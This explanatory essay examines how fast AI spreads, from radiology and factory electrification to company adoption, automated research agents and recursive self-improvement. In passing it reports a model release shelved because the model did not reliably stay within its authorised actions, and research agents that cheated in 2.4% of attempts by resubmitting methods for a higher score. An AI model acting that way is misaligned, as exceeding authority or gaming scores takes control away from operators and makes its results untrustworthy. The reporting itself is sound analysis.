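Growth of 56% is plausible. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT. Nobody laid off radiologists, because the number of scans grew too. Scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors ordered more of them when they could get results sooner. Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to a fall in price or, as here, in waiting time. Better scanners also contributed to the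 increase, and Issue Number One (2026) attributes much of the present growth to an ageing population and more cancer.

The lower half of the table applies to radiologists like Hinton's former student. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home, reading images all day and hardly ever speaking to a patient. If AI could read scans instantly and without human help, no plausible growth in demand would protect their jobs. Even for other radiologists, extra demand creates more image-reading work only while a person has to look at each scan. Hinton now expects the number of scans to keep growing and AI to read nearly all of them. If that happens, these radiologists' protection will come from the 64% of their work that isn't reading scans.

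### A success in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists' time comes from the MASAI trial, which enrolled 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were told to read the image themselves before looking at the marks.

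The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
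| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. For interval cancers, the researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this aim. The ecancer press report says that the method reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

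Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest early type, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up could show whether the earlier diagnoses save lives.

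The saving came from removing the second reader. Radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group, compared with 2.07 in the standard group, and a radiologist still looked at every examination. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same method would save almost nothing. The trial used 16 radiologists and one make of X-ray machine, so other programmes may get different results.

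The study took almost five years from the first enrolment to the main result, about as long as Hinton had allowed for the whole change. More powerful AI could not have shortened most of that time, because the researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer.

### Reading without a doctor

A few AI products are legally allowed to work without a doctor reading the image. Mousa's example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. It is approved only for adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and the software must reject poor photographs and refer those patients to a specialist. The maker accepts liability for the software's errors if the clinic follows these conditions. This removes the insurance problem, but the company can accept liability because the task is so narrow.

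General models, which could report everything in a scan, would remove the need for a separate product for each finding. Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some systems now draft preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor, but less well than a specialist in that kind of image. He adds that it creates more work than it saves, for instance by mistaking a nipple for a possible tumour. This is one doctor's impression, but it suggests that AI is already useful where no specialist is available.

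A general model would be much harder to test than IDx-DR. MASAI's result on interval cancers was based on about 175 cases among 106,000 women. For a condition ten times as rare, a trial would need about a million patients to be equally precise, and a radiologist must watch for hundreds of conditions. Makers of driverless cars have the same difficulty with fatal crashes, which are also rare.

There may also be a limit to what software can detect in a single image. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, several mammography systems had nearly the same accuracy on Norwegian data. Given a randomly chosen woman with cancer and another without it, each system gives the woman with cancer the higher score about 92 or 93% of the time. The researchers suggest this may be close to the maximum. Updating one system raised the share of screen-detected cancers with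 the top risk score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but made no difference for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many of these may not have been visible yet when the women were screened.

### What the forecast got wrong

Hinton was partly right about what software would be able to do. Within five years of his forecast, it could outperform radiologists on selected tasks under test conditions, but after ten years it still could not replace them across the full range of scans in ordinary hospitals. His defence that he was wrong only about the timing explains just part of the error. If his revised date is right, software will read most scans automatically by about 2031.

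The larger mistake was to assume that software able to read scans could replace radiologists. That would have been wrong even if the software had arrived on time, because reading scans took up only about a third of a hospital radiologist's day and the number of scans was growing. The advice to stop training radiologists was also riskier than the prediction. Following it would have deprived American hospitals of over a thousand new specialists a year during a shortage, whereas training too many would have left some of them looking for other work.

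Gans compares radiologists to the canary that miners carried to detect gas, and finds their continued employment encouraging for other workers. But radiologists have had unusual protection. Programmers and translators do not usually need a licence, and their clients can often accept a draft that contains errors. The radiologists' case is therefore fairly good evidence about other jobs with high stakes, varied duties and growing demand, but weak evidence about the rest.

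The forecast's failure is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Radiologists' other duties protect them from software that only reads scans, but most of those duties are cognitive too, so AGI could do much of that work as well. Radiologists would then have to rely on patients wanting to talk to a person and on insurers refusing to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked.

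## Generative AI in companies

Licensing and malpractice insurance slow the adoption of AI in radiology, but most office work requires neither. Firms of every kind can buy generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, and anyone with a web browser can try it. If implementation is a bottleneck in office work too, the problem extends well beyond medicine and traffic.

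Economists call steam, electricity and computers general purpose technologies because nearly every industry can use them. Long before ChatGPT, they had found that such technologies are slow to make an economy more productive. Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate, remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1990) pointed out that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, which generate electricity. Electric light had reached only 3% of American homes by 1899. He explained the delay largely through the history of factories.

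### Why factories took forty years to go electric

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-powered factory worked. One engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. The whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

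Electric motors probably entered factories in 1883, and at first they just replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Connecticut in the mid-1890s, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Some manufacturers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel accounted for only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving in coal reduced that cost by at most 0.75%.

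The big gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them instead of lining them up under a shaft, run cranes where the belts had been, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports and said that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers were early adopters with a success to report, so the usual gain may have been smaller.

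Engineers therefore knew about the gain by 1901, but most factories took another two decades to get it. Motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, just under 25% in 1909, over 53% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929. Devine thinks that individual motors became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s.

Several things kept factories from reorganizing around electric motors. Few owners would write off a steam plant that still worked, so the new layouts appeared mainly in new buildings. Toolmakers kept designing machines for belts. In 1904 an engineer called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Cheap power from regional utilities arrived only after about 1914. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

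Productivity followed the same timetable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the increases probably had a common cause.

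Higher wages may also have contributed to the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers had a new reason to use labour carefully just as electricity gave them a way to do it. David and Wright think the surge needed both, which makes its timing partly an accident, since the same motors might have raised productivity later if labour had been cheaper.

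Steam was also slow to raise British productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that it did so only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt's patent, because steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to matter. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, generalises from such cases, arguing that a general purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which typically take decades to put in place.

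He calls enthusiasts long-sighted because they see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. He also warns that when early promises fail, people make the opposite mistake and dismiss the technology as a fraud, although its long-run effects may be as large as anyone hoped.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this way of thinking to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and expect AI to take decades to become about as important.

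"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from an idea to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method or a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in predicting criminal or insurance risk, most institutions still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

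Their central claim is that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so improving the system does not remove them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their companion essay of September 2025, says that effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They were therefore puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, led readers to agree with them. The quality of a model is not evidence for or against a theory about slow adoption.

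The launch of GPT-5 illustrates their third stage. OpenAI already had models that reasoned at length before answering, but out of habit, hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their release. GPT-5 chose automatically between quick and slow reasoning, and use of the slower kind rose dramatically. But because one change to the product largely solved the problem, the case also shows that not every barrier to adoption lasts for decades.

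*Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, suggests that progress will be slow where AI has to learn from real-world trials. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of practice against itself, while Waymo had to learn from trials on real roads. Much of a programmer's work is closer to chess, since a computer can run the code and check the result within seconds. An insurance company, however, cannot quickly test many ways of reorganising itself.

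The framework is persuasive about the order of events but not about how long they take. The four stages do not imply decades. That estimate comes from historical comparisons with technologies such as electricity, which needed power stations, new machine tools and new buildings, whereas most firms already have the computers and internet connections that AI requires. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis strikes many readers as almost a tautology. When their critics asked what the world of 2027 would look like, they answered that it would look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. Their refusal may be honest, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Like Brooks's time scales, the theory leaves the date of AGI open.

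### What firms report

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. It used to ask only about producing goods or services, then broadened the question to any business function. The reported share jumped when the question changed, so a chart that joins the two series shows a surge in adoption that did not happen. On the broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

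The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which is fast by historical standards, though slow by those of AI news. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of users, rises by the same amount each year. For AI, the rise is about 0.38 a year. For electric drive, it was between 0.12 and 0.19 a year from 1899 to 1919. AI is therefore spreading two to three times as fast, and if the pace held, half of American businesses would be using it by about the end of 2029.

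The comparison favors AI, though, because a business counts as a user if one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot, whereas the figures for motors measure the power available to drive machines. Four percentage points is also a small change to project a curve from.

Many people can use generative AI without using it for much of their work. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, cite a 2024 estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a forty-hour week. The figures are two years old and surely too low now, but a current estimate of hours would be more useful than another count of firms that use AI.

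In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of survey respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI could be useful to companies even though the figure stayed at 37%, because the firms in that group may be gaining more than they did a year ago. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity, since customers may get the benefit through lower prices when every competitor adopts the same tool. And the figures are managers' own estimates. Still, if agents were already replacing large amounts of paid work, more of the firms using them would probably notice it in their accounts. The result is consistent with the early years of electrification, when factories used electric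 motors to turn their old shafts.

### Why faster coding produces so few extra products

AI ought to show results first in software, because the work is digital, programmers like new tools, and a computer can check much of what they write. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that 802 developers submitted pull requests, which are packages of proposed changes to a shared program, at 2.09 times the baseline rate. This is a large increase in submitted work, but the rate does not measure how much of that work was useful.

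MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while the number of software releases rose by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck can account for most of that loss. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 30 are spent on coding and 70 on design, testing, security checks, approval and finding out what customers want. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 days and the project takes 73, which makes the project about 1.37 times faster (100/73). Even if coding were instant, the project would still take 70 days, a speed-up of about 1.43 times.

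The same sum works backwards. Activity that is 180% higher is 2.8 times the old level, and releases rose to 1.3 times theirs. If activity measured speed, and coding took a share p of the work behind a release, then:

1 / (1 − p + p/2.8) = 1.3

This gives p ≈ 0.36, a plausible share for coding. The exact value is not reliable, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity may not mean faster work. But a bottleneck of this kind would produce roughly this gap between the two numbers, even if every extra line of code were good.

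In practice, faster coding can lengthen the other stages. If the additional code in the example needs ten more days of checking, the project takes 83 days and the speed-up falls to 1.20. The lack of extra downloads suggests that people's limited time to try new software is another constraint. Some of the new releases may also be less useful than the old ones, or too recent to have attracted users.

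None of these limits is fixed. The 70 days are also mostly thinking and talking, so a system that could interview customers, test the product and prepare the security review would shorten them too. Today's disappointing totals come from tools that speed up one part of the job, so they are weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all of it.

### The case for a much faster spread

Users and revenue have grown faster than the comparison with electrification would suggest. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. Its annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue scaled to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios (September 2026) reported from unnamed sources that a similar measure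 of OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion. A source told Reuters (August 2026) that the figure for its rival Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

Revenue is better evidence of generative AI's usefulness than the number of users, because customers who get nothing for their money eventually stop paying. People can use ChatGPT for free on phones they already own, whereas a family that wanted a computer in 1983 had to spend a large sum. Revenue can still mislead, since firms may be buying AI in the hope of gains they have not had yet.

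If the reports are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. Steam was too small to affect national productivity for decades, and AI revenue of this size is too small as well. But OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled in a year, far faster than steam ever grew, and two more years of that growth across the industry would take AI revenue past 1% of world output.

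In *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which he says took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He thinks AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way, including company revenue, though he gives no figures.

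He expects a short gap mainly because AI could do its own integration. Companies that bought computers had to find technicians, security experts and specialist software, whereas an AGI could start connecting itself to a company's records the day after the contract is signed, while also writing a plan for training the staff.

Suppliers of new technology have helped customers integrate it before. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free, because the gains from individual motors did not come automatically. OpenAI now sends its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, which makes farm machinery. The number of engineers a supplier can hire limits how much of this work it can do. If AI could do the engineers' work, a supplier could use as many AI engineers as its computers could run, and AI adoption would avoid one of the constraints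 on electrification.

Alexander attributes almost all the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the history of the factories. No regulator made owners keep their line shafts, yet they kept them for decades because the old plant still worked and a new one cost money. An established firm's contracts, procedures and managers are similar obstacles to change. An AI could draw up an excellent plan for replacing them, but someone with the authority and the wish to carry it out would still be needed. Devine's account suggests that new firms could change faster. New factories adopted the new layout while old ones delayed, and firms founded after AGI could likewise be built around it from the start. The speed of change would then depend partly on how quickly they took customers from their older rivals.

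Ten years is still a reasonable middle estimate. Electric motors took twenty years to go from under 5% of factory drive to just over half, and AI needs far less new equipment. Alexander also expects AI to become clearly smarter than the best human experts in most fields about four years after AGI, so in most of the futures he imagines, this happens before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. If that happened, the history of motors would be little help in predicting how fast AI spreads, because smarter AI might be better at persuading companies to adopt it.

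### The release that OpenAI shelved

An AI that installs itself needs passwords, access to customer records and permission to change working systems, so the firm must trust it to stay within its instructions. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

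A small failure rate matters a lot when AI agents take many actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 100 actions a day and stays within its authority 99.99% of the time. The company would have ten breaches a day. Most might be trivial, but a single one could delete a customer's data or get into another firm's network, so someone would have to check them all.

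The decision shows that a model can be finished as research and still not be a product. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between the first two stages, but not their emphasis on limits outside the system, because a tendency to exceed its authority is a property of the model, and better training might remove it. One shelved release also does not imply a delay of decades. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had begun reaching customers earlier in September, so they lost only an upgrade.

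### How far scepticism about speed can go

The philosopher Dan Williams broadly agrees with the sceptics but thinks many of them claim too much. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, November 2026) describes the view he doubts as three predictions for the next few years: that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world soon after they arrive, faster than electricity or the internet did.

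Williams describes a responsible sceptic as someone who accepts that AI capabilities are advancing quickly and does not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. He counts Narayanan among these sceptics, though Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view would seem sceptical only inside Silicon Valley. Williams knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. He thinks the arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than the enthusiasts expect. In his view, sceptics therefore have to allow that the enthusiasts might be right, and governments should plan with that possibility in mind.

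The evidence from companies supports his caution. It is good evidence that today's tools change firms slowly, but all of it comes from systems that do parts of jobs under supervision. In 1895, an accountant who valued electric motors by the coal they saved would have put their value at less than 1% of costs. He would have seen little in the national productivity figures over the next twenty years to change his mind, but his estimate would have badly understated the motors' effect in the 1920s.

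## Research ideas written by language models and then carried out

The argument that implementation is the bottleneck assumes that ideas come easily. The support for this so far has been anecdotal, such as the two groups that presented the same robot-mapping technique in 1985. Researchers at Stanford University have since run an experiment that bears directly on the claim, comparing research ideas from people with ideas from a language model and then paying other people to carry the ideas out.

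### Rating ideas on paper

For the first stage, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 specialists in language processing and paid each $300 to write one idea. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means wording a model's instructions to get better answers, because one person can test such an idea without much hardware. The writers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias or avoiding factual errors, and spent 5.5 hours on average.

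The researchers matched each human idea with one on the same topic from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The model looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic and ranked the distinct ones. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers could not identify the source from the writing.

Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

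The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it around the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. When the researchers used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the choice 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference agreed 66% of the time.

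### Carrying the ideas out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) reported the second stage in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They let 43 researchers choose a topic and randomly gave each of them an idea from the first stage, without revealing its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 a model's. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of test data, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, 113 on the human ideas and 94 on the model's. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and the code, also without knowing the source of the idea.

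| Scale (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | Model ideas, before and after | Change | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

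The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four scales, and the model's ideas lost their lead on every one. They ended slightly behind, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on everything except novelty. Counting each idea once is safer, because four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the human ideas were better in the end.

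Part of the fall may be due to lucky scores at the start. The 24 model ideas began with an average overall score of 5.38, while the model's own top-ranked ideas in the first stage averaged 4.83, so luck could account for about half a point of the two-point drop. Another small part came from impractical plans. Six of the model's ideas called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the people carrying them out used software instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the model's ideas still fell significantly further than the human ideas.

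The reviewers' comments suggest a more general reason. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simpler method or cost too much to run.

### Are good ideas easy?

The experiment supports Brooks in one sense. Writing an idea took a person 5.5 hours, and carrying it out took nearly twenty times as long. The result was a four-page paper, which is still far from a product.

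But good ideas were rare. After execution, the average overall score was about 4 out of 10 for human ideas and 3.4 for the model's. Scores given before execution correlated only weakly with the later scores on most scales, and the model ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to excite them less than the others once someone had tried them. If experts cannot recognise a good idea without a hundred hours of work, then implementation is partly a way of finding good ideas, and the slogan "ideas are easy, implementation is hard" wrongly treats the two as separate.

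Implementation also improves ideas. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. They compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the pairs. Si and colleagues had to forbid changes to the method, or they would have been testing someone else's idea. This made the comparison fair, but it also kept researchers from improving weak ideas as they normally would.

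Newer models write more polished proposals, but their ideas may still be narrow in range. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work behind 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea each time. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the published ideas had already been through the process that Li and Chen describe, while the models had a single attempt.

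If people find good ideas mainly by trying many of them, making ideas easier to implement would help people find good ideas faster as well as use them faster. It therefore matters a lot whether machines can implement and test ideas.

### How long a task can a machine finish?

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on this by the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to the model. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

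chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model may take much less time.

The horizon has grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

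A 50% horizon is a poor measure of the work a model can do dependably. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's table from the month before listed a model with a 50% horizon of more than five hours. Most of the difference is probably due to the report's describing tasks that agents could complete reliably, rather than half the time.

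METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Researchers often have neither, and two studies from 2026 suggest that this difference matters more than task length.

### The same model with and without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no program can score. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. One of the original researchers then graded the agent's paper as a conference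 reviewer would.

The agents did all of the engineering, although most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to step in only for a bug in the agent software and for matters such as passwords and deadlines. But the graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

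Both graders noted that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own, so a shortage of ideas was not the main problem. But the agents gave up the ambitious hypotheses after quick tests on small or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing course.

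Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were also co-authors of the study, knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had already argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects will come slowly. But the researchers published the reviews and logs, and when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

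Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got much better results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each kind, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching for ways to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results.

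The agents reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to larger models. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the people had up to eight hours to write an idea and no chance to test or improve it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky result more likely. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

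Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect how well they did. This fits the Stanford results, because the choice of idea matters a great deal when each one takes a hundred hours to carry out, but less when each takes half an hour and one can try 150 and keep the best. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full search cost at most $960 in model fees, or roughly $6 per attempt, before the cost of the chips. The Stanford team paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea.

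Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both studies, so its ability alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Chen and colleagues chose the problems, built the tests and made each attempt short. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when an approach had failed.

### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies say automation in their own laboratories has gone much further. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May. In September it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research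 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These figures come from companies that benefit from seeming to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this is missing from the model's 81-page safety document.

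The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of research. As in the ordinary software firms described earlier, faster coding speeds up only the coding part of the work. Anthropic reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in 2026 as in 2024 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Estimates of the productivity gain are lower, at 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers and about 4 times in Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview. These estimates all depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

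### Can AI research speed itself up?

If AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result could speed it up further, a feedback loop usually called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

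Cunningham and colleagues accept that the feedback exists and ask how strong it is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with no more staff or chips. In their model this happens when

r × b × c > 1

The three quantities describe one trip round the loop:

- **r** is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
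- **c** is the gain in capability from better algorithms, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It is about 6.5, which means that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points.
- **b** is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of capability.

The loop therefore sustains itself if b is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that b has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

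With b at 9%, an extra 1% of research effort produces about another 0.59% on the first pass through the loop, then 0.34%, and so on. The total, including the original 1%, approaches 2.4%. The loop therefore more than doubles the long-run effect of any added effort, but that effect fades unless companies keep adding people and chips. If b were 15%, each round would be as large as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate very rough, and changing its inputs can reverse the conclusion. One of the studies they cite puts the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency at ten times instead of three. If everything else stayed the same, r would be ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The 9% is uncertain too, because it comes from self-reported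 gains like those described above. Cunningham and colleagues also say that it has been rising.

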